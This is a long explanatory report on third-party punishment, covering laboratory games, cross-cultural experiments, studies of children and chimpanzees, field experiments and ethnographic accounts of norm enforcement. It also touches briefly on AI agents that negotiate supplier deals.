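# Third-party punishment in human evolution and what it implies for AI agents that enforce norms

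## What third-party punishment is and why it is a puzzle

Third-party punishment means penalizing someone for breaking a norm when the violation did not harm the punisher. For example, a small haulage company sues a manufacturer over unpaid bills and wins, but the manufacturer ignores the court's order to pay. A large retailer that buys from the same manufacturer hears about this. Although the manufacturer has not wronged the retailer, the retailer drops it and pays to find another supplier.

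The example is adapted from a paper on AI agents and democracy published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and it illustrates most of the terms needed later. A norm is a group's shared standard of permitted and forbidden behaviour, and members expect violations to bring some response. The norm here is that people who lose in court pay what they owe. A sanction is any response to a violation that leaves the violator worse off, from a disapproving remark to expulsion from the group. If the haulage company refuses ever to carry the manufacturer's goods again, that is second-party punishment, because the punisher suffered the harm. The retailer's refusal is third-party punishment, because the violation did not harm the retailer.

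This literature uses "punishment" broadly. The Knight paper's list runs from mocking and criticism through exclusion and ostracism to physical injury and material loss. On that reading, a buyer at the retailer who merely tells people at a trade fair that the manufacturer doesn't pay its debts has also punished it. This breadth affects how much there is to explain, because gossip takes little effort while changing suppliers may be expensive.

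Researchers also distinguish second from third parties in different ways. Experimenters usually go by who was harmed. Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, define the third party as a bystander who pays to punish a violation that does not directly harm their own interests. The Knight paper goes by whose standard the punisher applies. A second party retaliates on its own sense of right and wrong, while a third party acts on a judgement that the whole group shares. Oddly, under the Knight definition, a system already counts as third-party punishment if the haulage company seizes one of the manufacturer's trucks itself and everyone else stands aside only because the court has ruled in the haulage company's favour. The test of harm is simpler to apply, and this report uses it from here on.

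In *Third party punishment and social norms* (2004), the paper that established the laboratory study of the subject, Fehr and Fischbacher point out that groups could enforce very few norms if only victims punished violations. When somebody doesn't vote, no identifiable person loses anything, and when one member of a large work team slacks off, each colleague loses very little. Third parties are needed even where there is formal law. For most of human history no central authority existed to enforce norms, and even now, as the Knight paper notes, merchants enforce contracts partly by refusing to trade with firms known for breaking them.

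### Two games

Motives are hard to infer from cases like the retailer's. The retailer may care about the rule of law, want to look principled, or fear that a firm that cheats hauliers will eventually cheat shops. Experimenters therefore use simple games, played for real money, that remove some of these motives.

One of them is the dictator game, in which a "dictator" receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a recipient, who has no say. Fehr and Fischbacher added an observer. The dictator had 100 points, the recipient none and the observer 50, with each point worth 0.30 Swiss francs. The dictator could give the recipient anything from 0 to 50 points in steps of ten. The observer could then spend points to reduce the dictator's earnings, at a rate of three points for each point spent. If the dictator kept everything and the observer spent 10 points, the dictator fell from 100 to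 70, the observer fell from 50 to 40, and the recipient still had nothing. The observer got nothing back for spending those points. The players never learned one another's identities and each played only once, so the observer could not build a reputation or benefit later if the dictator behaved better.

An even split leaves all three players with 50 points. Since roles were assigned by chance, nobody had a good claim to more, and the experimenters took equal division to be the norm that a stingy dictator breaks. To avoid loaded language, they wrote "deduction points" in the instructions and never "punishment". They also had each observer decide in advance how to respond to every possible transfer. This method yields data even on transfers that dictators rarely choose, but observers may feel less anger than they would on seeing an actual unfair transfer.

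The game has two limitations. First, experimenters choose the price of punishment. Xiang and colleagues let each yuan spent remove two instead of three, so the amounts people pay in different studies are not directly comparable. Second, observers may punish out of envy. An observer with 50 points faces a dictator with up to 100, and someone who dislikes having less than others would pay to reduce the dictator's points even if no norm were involved. In the example above, spending 10 points narrows the gap from 50 to 30. The basic game cannot distinguish this motive from a wish to uphold fairness. It does count against a simpler theory, that people care only about getting a fair share of the total. The observer holds 50 of the 150 points, exactly a third, whatever the dictator does, and so under that theory should never punish.

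The other game is the public goods game, a model of any project that benefits everyone whether or not they helped. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put people in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens a round. Every token that a player put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A player who contributes *g* tokens, in a group that contributes *G* altogether, therefore ends the round with

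20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*.

Each contributed token costs its owner 0.6 tokens on balance and earns the group 1.6. Each player therefore does best by contributing nothing, even though the group does best when everyone contributes everything. In *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a study with the same parameters, each player ends with 32 tokens if all four contribute fully. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute fully, the free rider gets 44 and the others get 24 each. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20.

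Fehr and Gächter then added a punishment stage, in which players saw what each member had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Each punishment point took 10% off the target's income from the round. Larger punishments cost more per point. One point cost 1 token, three cost 4, and ten, enough to wipe out the target's income, cost 30. Many later experiments use a simpler rule, as in *The role of peer reward and punishment for public goods problems*, where each token spent on punishment takes three from the target.

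Purely selfish players should contribute nothing, with or without the punishment stage. Once the contributions are in, punishing costs money and brings none back, so a selfish player will not do it. Everyone can work that out in advance, so the possibility of punishment does not deter free riding.

By the definitions above, the punishers in this game are second parties. A free rider cuts the income of everyone else in the group from 32 to 24, so each of them has a grievance. They may also hope that punishment will improve behaviour in the next round. To rule out that motive, Fehr and Gächter ran a version in which a computer reshuffled 24 participants into new groups of four every round. Punishers had almost no chance of meeting the same people again and couldn't tell if they did. But the free rider had still just reduced their income. Public goods games are therefore mainly evidence about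 who will pay for deterrence, and the observer game is better evidence about people with no stake.

### Why it is a puzzle

In the public goods game with the three-for-one rule, Ann, Ben and Carla contribute all their tokens and Dan contributes none, so Dan has 44 and the others have 24 each. Dan would have had 32 if he had contributed too, so free riding leaves him worse off only if he loses more than 12 tokens to punishment. Ann spends five tokens to take 15 from him, which leaves Dan with 29, Ann with 19, and Ben and Carla with 24 each.

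Suppose Dan, having been punished, contributes in the next round. Ann, Ben and Carla then each earn 32 tokens instead of 24. All three gain 8 tokens, but only Ann paid to punish him. Each of them would do best if someone else did the punishing. If all three reason this way, nobody punishes and Dan goes on collecting 44.

Someone who keeps the norm but leaves the burden of punishing violators to others is a second-order free rider. The free riding is second-order because punishment is itself a public good, which people are tempted to let others provide. The burden need not be financial. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* lists effort and the risk of retaliation, both of which many people who have confronted a queue-jumper will recognise.

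The problem is worse if the group doesn't last. If the group stays together, Ann recovers her 5 tokens within a round, and the only puzzle is why she should be the one to pay. If it breaks up, she never gets them back. Sigmund (2007) points out that the punisher may then turn a defector into a cooperator whose contributions benefit only other people. The retailer is closer to this second case. If the manufacturer starts obeying courts, every firm that might one day have to sue it benefits, but the retailer bears the cost of switching suppliers.

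*Group Cooperation without Group Selection: Modest Punishment Can Recruit Much Cooperation* describes how the problem gets worse over generations. Cooperators who don't punish do slightly better than those who do, so they gradually replace the punishers. Once punishers are scarce, free riders have little to fear and spread. Cooperators can also respond to free riders by withholding their own contributions, but this hurts them as well. If Ann, Ben and Carla all withhold their tokens, Dan drops from 44 to 20, but they drop from 24 to 20 and lose the chance of getting 32.

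Yet Fehr and Gächter's participants punished free riders heavily, including in the reshuffled groups. If money governed both how much people contribute and whether they punish, those who contribute less should also punish less. The experiments in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* provide evidence against this prediction.

Punishment raises two questions that need separate answers. Psychologists want to know what moves a person to punish in the moment, and anger is an obvious candidate. Evolutionary theorists want to know how a disposition that puts people at a disadvantage could survive among others who lack it. Even if anger moves Ann to punish, they still have to account for an anger that loses her money. The Knight paper mentions several proposals, including an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, a further norm that obliges people to punish, and the use of punishment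 to signal support for the group's order. Theorists have built formal models of such ideas, with quite different implications. Punishment by bystanders is harder to explain, because Ann had lost something to Dan, whereas the observer in the dictator game had lost nothing.

### The parts of an enforcement system

Paying the cost is only one step in enforcing a norm. Any system that does it, whether a village or a court or an online marketplace, has five parts:

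1. Someone notices the violation. The retailer has to hear that the manufacturer is defying the court.
2. The group classifies the act as punishable or not. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast call whatever supplies the shared answer a classification institution. It may be a court, as here, or just talk among neighbours.
3. Someone acts on the classification, and usually pays for it.
4. The target bears a cost, and has to connect it with what it did.
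5. Onlookers draw conclusions about the norm, the violator and the punisher.

The system can fail at any of these points. If the retailer's buyers think the court got it wrong, they may keep ordering. A manufacturer that loses a contract without hearing why may blame its prices and keep ignoring judges. This manufacturer lacks what the Knight paper calls normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust.

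Punishment can also influence people who only watch it. Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020), in *The source of punishment matters*, had people watch someone be punished for sharing unfairly in a dictator game. When an uninvolved party rather than the victim did the punishing, observers were more convinced that unfair sharing was unusual and unacceptable, and they then shared more themselves. A plausible reason is that a victim who punishes may only be retaliating, while a stranger has less reason to punish unless the rule matters.

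The laboratory games test little besides step 3. The software reports every transfer or contribution accurately, the deduction always reaches its target, and in the standard versions nobody else is watching. Participants rely on their own sense of fairness for classification. The games are therefore good evidence on whether people will pay to punish, but much weaker evidence on whether a whole system of enforcement would work outside the laboratory. The following sections cover these five parts, first for people and then for AI agents.

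AI agents are starting to do the retailer's job. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over time on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to negotiate supplier deals with binding terms. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Shoppers are more cautious. Only 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*. An agent instructed to choose suppliers on price, quality and punctuality has no reason to drop the manufacturer, and whether it should have one is disputed.

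## How much people will pay to punish on a stranger's behalf: experimental evidence

In *Third party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher had 66 students in Zurich play the dictator game once each with an observer, which gave them 22 observers. About 60% of observers paid to punish at every transfer short of an even split. Observers spent about 2.8 points more for every 10 the dictator withheld. When the dictator gave nothing, the average observer spent 14 points. Since some 40% spent nothing, those who did punish must have spent about 23 of their 50 points on average.

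Those 14 points took 42 from the dictator, so a dictator who kept everything ended with 58 points on average, 8 more than one who split evenly. Without punishment, the difference would have been 50. Recipients, who had to guess what the observer would do, expected dictators to lose 9.9 points for every 10 withheld, slightly more than the actual 8.4. At either rate, dictators gained little by giving less than half, yet they gave only 24.5 points on average, not far from what people give when nobody can punish them. The threat of punishment seems to have changed their behaviour little, although the comparison is rough because Fehr and Fischbacher ran no matching game without an observer.

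They also tested a norm of cooperation, using the prisoner's dilemma. Two players start with 10 points each, and each either keeps them or hands them all to the other player, in which case the experimenter triples them. Keeping the points always earns a player more, but two players who both hand them over earn 30 each, while two who both keep them earn 10. An observer with 40 points could then punish either player at the usual rate. Eleven of 24 observers punished a player who kept the points when the partner had handed theirs over. Only five punished when both players had kept their points, and they spent far less. So observers seem to have objected to keeping the points mainly when it exploited somebody who had cooperated.

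The punishment by those five observers is thin evidence that people punish for reasons other than envy. The experimenters had topped up both players' earnings, so two defectors held 25 points each while the observer held 40. Someone who dislikes having less than others has no reason to punish people who have less than they do. However, two of the 24 observers also punished a player who had cooperated with a defector, which no fairness norm recommends, so some of the punishment may be noise.

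### Victims and bystanders compared

Fehr and Fischbacher then had the same 94 participants play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs under two conditions. In one, participants could punish their own partner, and in the other they could punish only a member of a different pair. The experimenters arranged the pairs so that no two participants could trade favours by punishing each other's partners.

| | Punishing one's own partner for defecting | Punishing a defector in another pair who exploited a cooperator |
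|---|---|---|
| Share who punished | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Average points spent | 8.40 | 3.09 |
| Points the defector lost | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| Points the defector gained by defecting | 10 | 10 |

Bystanders were nearly as likely to punish as victims were, but they spent little more than a third as much. Defection was therefore a clear loss when victims punished it but still slightly profitable when bystanders did. A defector who exploited a cooperator and faced a bystander ended with 30.7 points, against 28.3 for a player who had cooperated. (Cooperators would have ended with 30, but a few participants punished them too.) The dictator game gave the same result. For every 10 points a dictator withheld, victims took away 13.6 and bystanders about 6, so a dictator facing a bystander did best by giving 10 points out of 100.

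Bystanders failed to make cheating unprofitable, but Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that this may be because the design had only one third party. Two outsiders who each spent 3.09 points would have taken about 18.5 points from a defector who had gained 10. Fehr and Fischbacher are hopeful because several bystanders are usually around in real life. Their hope depends on each bystander continuing to pay when others could pay instead, and the second-order free rider problem is a reason to doubt that. A game with a single observer removes the temptation to leave the punishing to others.

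As outsiders, participants who had cooperated with their own partner also punished more, spending an average of 3.65 points on a defector who had exploited someone in another pair, compared with 1.93 points for participants who had defected. The groups were small, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Still, 40% of the defectors paid to punish a defector in another pair, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people punish only out of loyalty to a rule they keep.

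In the best-known study in this field, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter had groups play the public goods game for six rounds without punishment and six with it. According to Sigmund, contributions fell in the rounds without punishment and climbed quickly in the rounds with it, even in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round. Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger at free riders. In later public goods games, people paid substantial amounts to punish even when the punishment took effect only after all interaction was over, so a wish to improve the target's behaviour during the game cannot be the whole motive. But these punishers were all victims, and the Zurich comparison suggests that people without a grievance would punish much less.

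### Fifteen populations

Almost all of these participants were university students in rich countries. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) ran the games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, Siberian hunters, Fijian fishers, people in Accra and people in rural and urban Missouri. The stake was a day's local wage. The observer received half that sum and could spend a fifth of that half to take 30% of the stake from the dictator. As in Zurich, each unit spent took three from the dictator, but observers could only impose the fixed fine or decline to, not choose how much to spend.

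Overall, two-thirds of observers paid to punish a dictator who gave nothing. The share was about 28% among the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia, and over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, fewer observers punished as the offer rose towards half.

Individual characteristics such as age and wealth explain little of this spread. Henrich and colleagues worked out the lowest offer that each observer would leave unpunished. Population alone accounted for 38% of the variation in that threshold. Adding age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth raised the figure only to 41%, and those characteristics without population accounted for 11%. In the same project, people in larger and more complex societies punished on others' behalf more often.

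The fixed fine was too small to make selfishness unprofitable, however willing observers were to punish. A dictator who kept the whole stake and was certain to pay the fine still ended up with 70% of it, while an even split left 50%. The experiment therefore measures how willing observers are to punish, but it can't show whether punishment deters selfishness.

Victims' willingness to punish varied just as much. Henrich and colleagues also ran the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Overall, 56.5% of recipients rejected an offer of 10%, but fewer than 15% did so in five societies. Given each population's rejection rates, proposers would have earned the most by offering 10% in eight populations and 50% in two.

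Populations that punished more also gave more in a dictator game with no observer. Where observers' average threshold was 10 percentage points higher, dictators gave 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points more, depending on how the researchers adjusted the estimate. Henrich and colleagues take this as support for theories in which punishment and generosity develop together through culture and genes. But the confidence interval around the simplest estimate runs from 0.3 to 5.1 points, and a correlation across so few populations cannot show whether punishment made people generous or whether something else, such as dependence on markets, produced both.

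### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

In six of the 14 non-student populations, recipients in the ultimatum game became more likely to reject offers as the offers rose from half of the stake towards all of it. In two of these six, at least half of the recipients rejected an offer of the whole stake. Whatever their reason, recipients who rejected these offers were giving up money to punish generosity, and Henrich and colleagues argue that confusion is an unlikely cause.

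Some people also pay to punish those who cooperated or followed the norm, which is called antisocial punishment. It was rare in Zurich, where about 15% of participants paid to punish a cooperator in another pair. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a public goods game with punishment among students in 16 cities and found that it was common in some of them. In Boston and Copenhagen, players directed nearly all of their punishment at people who had contributed less than they had. In Athens and Muscat, they punished those who had contributed as much or more about as heavily as they punished free riders. Part of this was revenge, as free riders who had been fined in one round sometimes punished high contributors in the next. Antisocial punishment was more common where people reported weaker norms of civic cooperation and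 where the rule of law was weaker, and in those cities punishment raised contributions much less.

Even punishment that follows a norm faithfully can do harm if the norm is bad. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes an experiment that changed the returns of the public goods game so that contributing made the group poorer. Groups of four that could punish contributed more than groups that could not, and so lost more money. The players apparently already believed that contributing is the decent thing to do, and they enforced that norm in a setting where it made no sense.

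Both findings suggest that people who are willing to punish don't necessarily want to promote cooperation. They will pay to enforce some standard, but whether the group benefits depends on the standard.

### Children and chimpanzees

Some children punish on a stranger's behalf by age six. If the disposition came purely from schooling, courts and markets, it should appear late and only in some places. In *Costly Third-Party Punishment in Young Children* (2015), Katherine McAuliffe, Jillian Jordan and Felix Warneken showed five- and six-year-olds a proposed division of sweets between two absent children, which they could let through or block. Six-year-olds blocked selfish divisions more often than fair ones. Some did so even when they had to give up some of their own sweets, though this deterred many of them. Five-year-olds did not distinguish between fair and selfish divisions.

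ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes a study by Bailey House, Joan Silk and colleagues of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. Third-party punishment developed similarly in all six, beginning in middle childhood. In at least some of the societies, information about what others consider right affected how children used it.

These results are compatible with an evolved readiness to punish, but they don't establish one. The similar timing in six places could reflect shared biology, or it could arise because children everywhere grow up among adults who enforce rules. By age six, a child has spent years watching adults scold other people's children. The influence of norms does suggest that children learn what to punish, which fits the variation that Henrich and colleagues found among adults.

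Experiments with chimpanzees can help show when third-party punishment arose, because a trait that humans share with them probably predates the split between the two lines. In *No Third-Party Punishment in Chimpanzees* (2012), Katrin Riedl, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello let captive chimpanzees retaliate against a thief by making the stolen food collapse out of the thief's reach. Dominant animals did so when the food was their own, but not when the thief had robbed another chimpanzee, even a relative. This suggests that second-party punishment is older and that punishment on behalf of strangers arose in the human line. However, the study tested only one kind of offence in one captive group, and the experiment relies on chimpanzees seeing theft from another as an offence at all.

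### Do the games create what they measure?

In the laboratory, an observer receives some money, learns that one stranger has been mean to another, and can either keep the money or spend it to take points from the mean one. Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough argue in *Do Humans Really Punish Altruistically?* (2013) that several features of this design encourage punishment. The role implies that the participant's task is to decide how much to punish. Observers also usually commit themselves in advance, so the experiments record a prediction of their anger rather than a reaction to an actual wrong.

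They ran an experiment without these features, in which victims of unfair treatment punished but witnesses did not. Witnesses reported more envy of the unfair player's gains than moral anger. In a further experiment, people who only imagined the situation overestimated how angry it would make them. Pedersen, William McAuliffe and McCullough followed this in 2018 with five experiments in which a stranger insulted either the participant or somebody else while the participant watched. Participants punished insults to themselves and, to a lesser degree, insults to a friend. Insults to a stranger made them somewhat angry, but they did not act, with one exception across the five experiments. In that case other people were present, and the witness may have wanted to avoid looking indifferent.

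Peter Kriss, Roberto Weber and Erte Xiao reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Turning a Blind Eye, but Not the Other Cheek* (2016). They gave would-be punishers a way to avoid punishing without openly declining. Bystanders tended to use it, while victims did not. This suggests that many bystanders who punish in the standard game do so reluctantly, because otherwise they would have to admit in front of an experimenter that they don't care.

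In 2016, Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and David Rand replied most directly to these objections by varying two of the suspect features of the game. Giving observers more money reduced the envy they reported but did not significantly change how much they punished. Having them respond to a real transfer instead of a list of possible ones also made no significant difference to punishment. Punishment was correlated with anger but not with envy. These results answer the objections about envy and advance decisions fairly well, but they don't address experimenter demand, because observers still had little to do except punish or do nothing.

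The cross-cultural data are a second reason to doubt that the format alone produced the punishment, since the same format yielded rates of 28% in one place and over 90% in another. The difference could arise because people in some societies are more anxious than others to do what a visiting researcher seems to want, and the design of Henrich and colleagues does not rule this out. But that would not easily explain why observers everywhere punished less as offers approached half, unless they shared the view that half was fair. The games seem at least to measure which acts people regard as punishable, but I would trust them much less as a measure of how often those people would punish unprompted.

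The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, quoted by the British Psychological Society, raised a separate, evolutionary objection to the 15-population study. He argued that people in ancestral societies lived in small groups where everyone knew everyone, so anonymous punishment would have been "rare to nonexistent" and selection could not have shaped a response to it. Krasnow (2016) makes the same point against the idea that punishment exists to keep fellow group members useful to the group, however much it harms the punisher. That idea requires a mind designed to punish members of one's own group whom one will never meet again, and such people are common in cities but not in foraging bands.

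On the rival account, bystanders punish someone who cheats a third person to deter him from cheating them next. Xiang and colleagues tested this by asking Chinese undergraduates to imagine that the dictator was either a stranger or a close friend, whom they had to name. Participants punished friends less than strangers, as favouritism predicts. But they punished a friend more severely when the victim was also the dictator's friend. Favouritism does not predict this, but a sense of threat could explain it, since someone who mistreats one friend may mistreat another. Participants who saw more threat to themselves also punished more, and the statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation. However, the friends and the transaction were imagined, and Pedersen and his colleagues distrust this kind of evidence.

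Tooby and Krasnow accept that people punish in the games but deny that this behaviour evolved to be disinterested. A habit that once protected the punisher among acquaintances may misfire among strangers in a laboratory.

### Streets and stations

Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis studied punishment outside the laboratory in *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012). Their actors dropped litter in the main underground station in Athens or blocked the side of the escalator that people use for walking. Bystanders did not know they were in an experiment and had received no money to spend on punishing. Most walked on, but a minority told the violator off. Unprompted third-party punishment of strangers therefore does happen, but at a rate well below the 60% among the Zurich observers. The most likely reason is fear of retaliation, a risk that the anonymous games remove.

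With Bettina Rockenbach, the two ran further experiments at German railway stations. In one, published in 2014, the violator later needed help, and some bystanders who had seen the littering withheld it. Fewer bystanders confronted the violator when they had this option. Another experiment, from 2016, compared a minor littering offence with a worse one. The worse offence made people angrier but no more likely to punish. Laboratory observers, by contrast, add 2.8 points of punishment for every 10 points a player withholds. A larger fine costs the laboratory punisher only money, but a bystander on a platform may reasonably expect a worse offender to be more dangerous.

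In *Direct and Indirect Punishment of Norm Violations in Daily Life* (2020), Catherine Molho, Joshua Tybur, Paul Van Lange and Daniel Balliet had about 250 people report some 1,500 violations from their daily lives. People were more likely to confront offenders when they were the victims themselves, had more power than the offender, or valued the relationship. They were more likely to gossip when they had less power, cared less about the offender, felt disgust, or thought the offence serious. Self-reports have biases, since people may forget the violations they let pass. Even so, the results match those from the stations. When confronting an offender is risky, people who want to respond do so in ways he cannot easily trace.

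In the games, most people will pay to punish a stranger's wrong, but this does not hold on the street. The evidence as a whole supports a weaker claim, that most people disapprove and some will impose a penalty when doing so is safe and takes little sacrifice.

### Whether disapproval is enough

Everyday punishment may consist mostly of frowns, remarks and gossip, and some earlier experiments suggested that these keep people cooperating at a lower cost than fines. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, suspected that those experiments had been too short. In one survey of 237 public goods games, only three studies ran for more than 30 rounds. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay ran theirs for 40 and did not tell players when the game would end.

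The participants were 224 Canadian students in 56 groups of four. In some groups, members could pay to cut one another's earnings by 10% per lab dollar spent. In others, they could send each other up to ten points of disapproval, which cost nothing to send and did not reduce earnings. Members of a third set of groups could do neither. In a fourth set, members rated their disapproval of one another, but nobody else saw the ratings.

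For the first seven rounds, contributions rose in both the groups with fines and the groups with disapproval, with little difference between them. By the last seven rounds, groups with fines were contributing about 33 more lab dollars per round, out of a possible 80, than groups with disapproval. Contributions in the disapproval groups had fallen back to the level of groups with neither option. Players in the disapproval groups sent more disapproval as contributions fell, but it no longer had any effect. Sparks and colleagues compare this to a teacher who never follows through, whom children soon learn to ignore.

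In the first seven rounds, groups with fines earned 19 lab dollars a round less than groups with disapproval. By the end they earned about 7 more, but a difference that size could easily be chance, so it remains unproven that fines pay for themselves even over 40 rounds.

Unexpectedly, the groups whose ratings nobody saw contributed more than any others from the first round, before any rating could have mattered. When Sparks and colleagues split these groups by date, only the first seven showed the effect, and they think it was probably a fluke. Groups of four vary enough that a control condition can produce an oddity of this size. The main contrast, between fines and public disapproval, held in both the earlier and the later sessions.

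The players in this study were victims of the free riders, and a bystander's disapproval might have more effect, as the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests. The players also had nothing to fear from each other outside the experiment, which is seldom true in ordinary life. Sparks and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which gossip raised cooperation much more when the group could then exclude the person it was about, and in which groups with both disapproval and fines did better than groups with only one of them. The buyer who tells a trade fair that the manufacturer ignores court orders spends almost nothing, and whether the manufacturer cares depends on whether some of the listeners will stop placing orders.

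## Who enforces norms in small-scale societies

In laboratory experiments, a lone observer pays to punish someone for wronging another person. Anthropologists who record disputes in small communities seldom describe anyone doing this, though they often describe outsiders getting involved. Sometimes a group agrees that an act deserves a penalty and its members impose it together, so that each bears a small part of the effort and risk. At other times outsiders mediate a settlement so that the offender and the victim can go on living near each other. The settlement, usually a payment to the victim, counts as a sanction because the offender loses something, but the mediator may spend only an afternoon arranging it.

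Someone who punishes alone bears the whole burden and may make an enemy. A group that punishes together must first agree on who is guilty. Mediation works only if both sides trust the mediator.

### Foragers who talk and move away

The Ju/'hoansi are a people of the Kalahari who until recently lived mainly by hunting and gathering. Wiessner's *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005) uses 308 conversations to examine how they enforced norms and what they lost by doing so. They usually responded to an offence with talk, from gossip and mockery to open criticism, which seems to have had little effect. In *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (2020), Wiessner traces about 30% of the gossip to competition and jealousy, and suggests that this may be why it changed so little. People can easily discount criticism from a rival.

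Speaking up could start a quarrel. Wiessner writes that when criticism in a foraging camp becomes too strident, people pack up and leave, then come together again over a marriage or a festivity once tempers have cooled. Leaving is easy when people own only what they can carry. It is also a kind of sanction, since a hunter whose neighbours keep leaving loses the people who would have shared their meat with him when his own hunt failed. Biologists call this partner choice. People cooperate with those who treat them well and avoid the rest, without having to confront anyone.

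The Hadza of Tanzania live in camps whose membership changes often. Frank Marlowe, the anthropologist who ran the games there for the 15-population study, found that the Hadza punished readily when they were the victims but rarely when someone else was. He argued that third-party punishment became important only in large, complex societies, where people can't leave a cheat behind as easily.

Some foragers had more formal procedures. In several Aboriginal Australian groups, an offender stood before a crowd while the people he had wronged harangued him and threw spears at his thighs. He dodged for a while and then let one hit him, which ended the matter. Singing, dancing or an exchange of sacred objects followed. The crowd organised the event, witnessed it and made sure it stopped, but left the spear-throwing to the victims.

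### Courts where bystanders help the offender pay

The Enga are a farming people of about 500,000 in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Between 2008 and 2019 Wiessner observed 333 cases in three of their village courts. Magistrates, most of them respected local men on minimal salaries, hear cases in the open air while 30 to more than 200 villagers listen. Marriage disputes made up 40% of the complaints, and most of the others concerned theft, debt, straying pigs, land or assault. Although the law allows magistrates to impose jail sentences of up to six months, they did not recommend jail or summon the police in any of the cases Wiessner observed.

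They usually ordered compensation. In property cases they set it at the value of what the victim had lost and added no penalty, since an extra charge might have led people to accuse them of taking sides.

Villagers took part in ways the laboratory games don't allow. Of the 311 cases that Wiessner analysed in detail, witnesses stepped forward in 75. The crowd jeered or swore in 35, mostly over outrageous adulteries. In 17, people put down money on the spot to help the offender pay. In one of these, a young drunkard's wife wanted a divorce. A leader in the crowd told the husband that he too had lost his father early, and laid down 160 kina (about 50 dollars) to compensate the wife. Like the observer in the laboratory games, the leader spent his own money over a wrong that had not hurt him, but he reduced the offender's loss instead of adding to it.

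More help came after the hearing. Wiessner followed up 42 cases, and in 27 of them the offender's side paid more than the court had ordered. In ten it paid less, sometimes because neighbours had persuaded the victim to accept what a poor man could afford. Distant relatives and people who were not kin made up 39% of the main helpers. They said they helped because of past favours, their own standing and a wish to end the trouble.

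Helpers can also refuse to contribute. In three of the 42 cases nobody contributed, because the offender was stingy or uncooperative or had offended before. Repeat offenders get little help, and people know that they will lose supporters if they don't reform. Refusing to contribute avoids the second-order free rider problem entirely, because people who refuse keep their money and so gain nothing by leaving the refusal to others.

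Wiessner explains the preference for compensation with an Enga saying, "You need a person". If a community punishes a wrongdoer, the victim gets nothing back and the wrongdoer may stop cooperating. She shows that people paid, but not that offenders reformed. Bystanders also had a stake in the outcome, since an assault or an adultery can start a fight between clans, and payments most often exceeded the court's order in marriage and assault cases. She left murder and tribal fighting out of the analysis, and 153 of the 333 disputes had begun with some form of violent retaliation. Among the Enga, the injured side often punishes first, and the rest of the community then tries to stop the quarrel from spreading.

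The Mentawai, who grow crops on islands off Sumatra, also settle most offences by payment, but with less involvement from the community. Singh and Garfield (2022) examined 444 verified transgressions there and found no evidence that third parties punished any of them. In most cases the offender's clan paid the victim's clan. When an offender was punished for refusing to pay, the victim always did the punishing, according to *How do third parties help maintain cooperation?*, a summary from IAST, a research institute in Toulouse. Third parties did mediate disputes. They made up about 75% of the mediators who were not government officials, and people preferred to call on shamans and elders.

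Compensation depended mainly on the offender's relationship with the victim. *How justice works in a small-scale society*, an account of the same research, describes a man who accused his great-uncle of stealing a pig and dropped the case when the uncle threatened to end their relationship. A family whose cow had died in a deer trap lowered its demand to stay on good terms with the trappers. When the researchers asked why a payment had been unusually high or low, people mentioned friendship, reciprocity and kinship. With one possible exception, nobody mentioned what third parties thought. A powerful or well-loved offender may therefore pay less than the offence deserves, with no outsider correcting the shortfall.

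### Cowards on Turkana raids

The best-documented case of punishment by a whole community comes from the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya with no central political authority. Mathew and Boyd studied 88 of their recent cattle raids on neighbouring peoples in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011). The larger raids involve several hundred men, most of whom are neither kin nor everyday companions. Each man faces about a 1% chance of being killed. A successful raid brings cattle to the raiders and deters attacks on Turkana who stayed at home, so a man who hangs back is safer and still benefits.

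A man's age-mates punish him for cowardice. They are a group born within four to seven years of one another who herd, feast and raid together. A man who sees cowardice reports it to them. If they agree that the accused is guilty, they may only criticize him, or they may beat him or make him slaughter an animal for them to eat. No single punisher bears much of the burden, and the group gets a meal when the penalty is an animal.

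In *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew (2017) asked Turkana adults to judge fictional warriors. One sees a coward from his own age group, tells his age-mates and joins them in beating the man. Another sees the same thing and does nothing. Participants said whether each had done right, and whether they would criticise him, help him if they met him on the road, or let him marry their daughter. They disapproved far more of the warrior who did nothing than of the one who joined the beating. They disapproved even more of warriors who beat a coward too severely or had an innocent man beaten.

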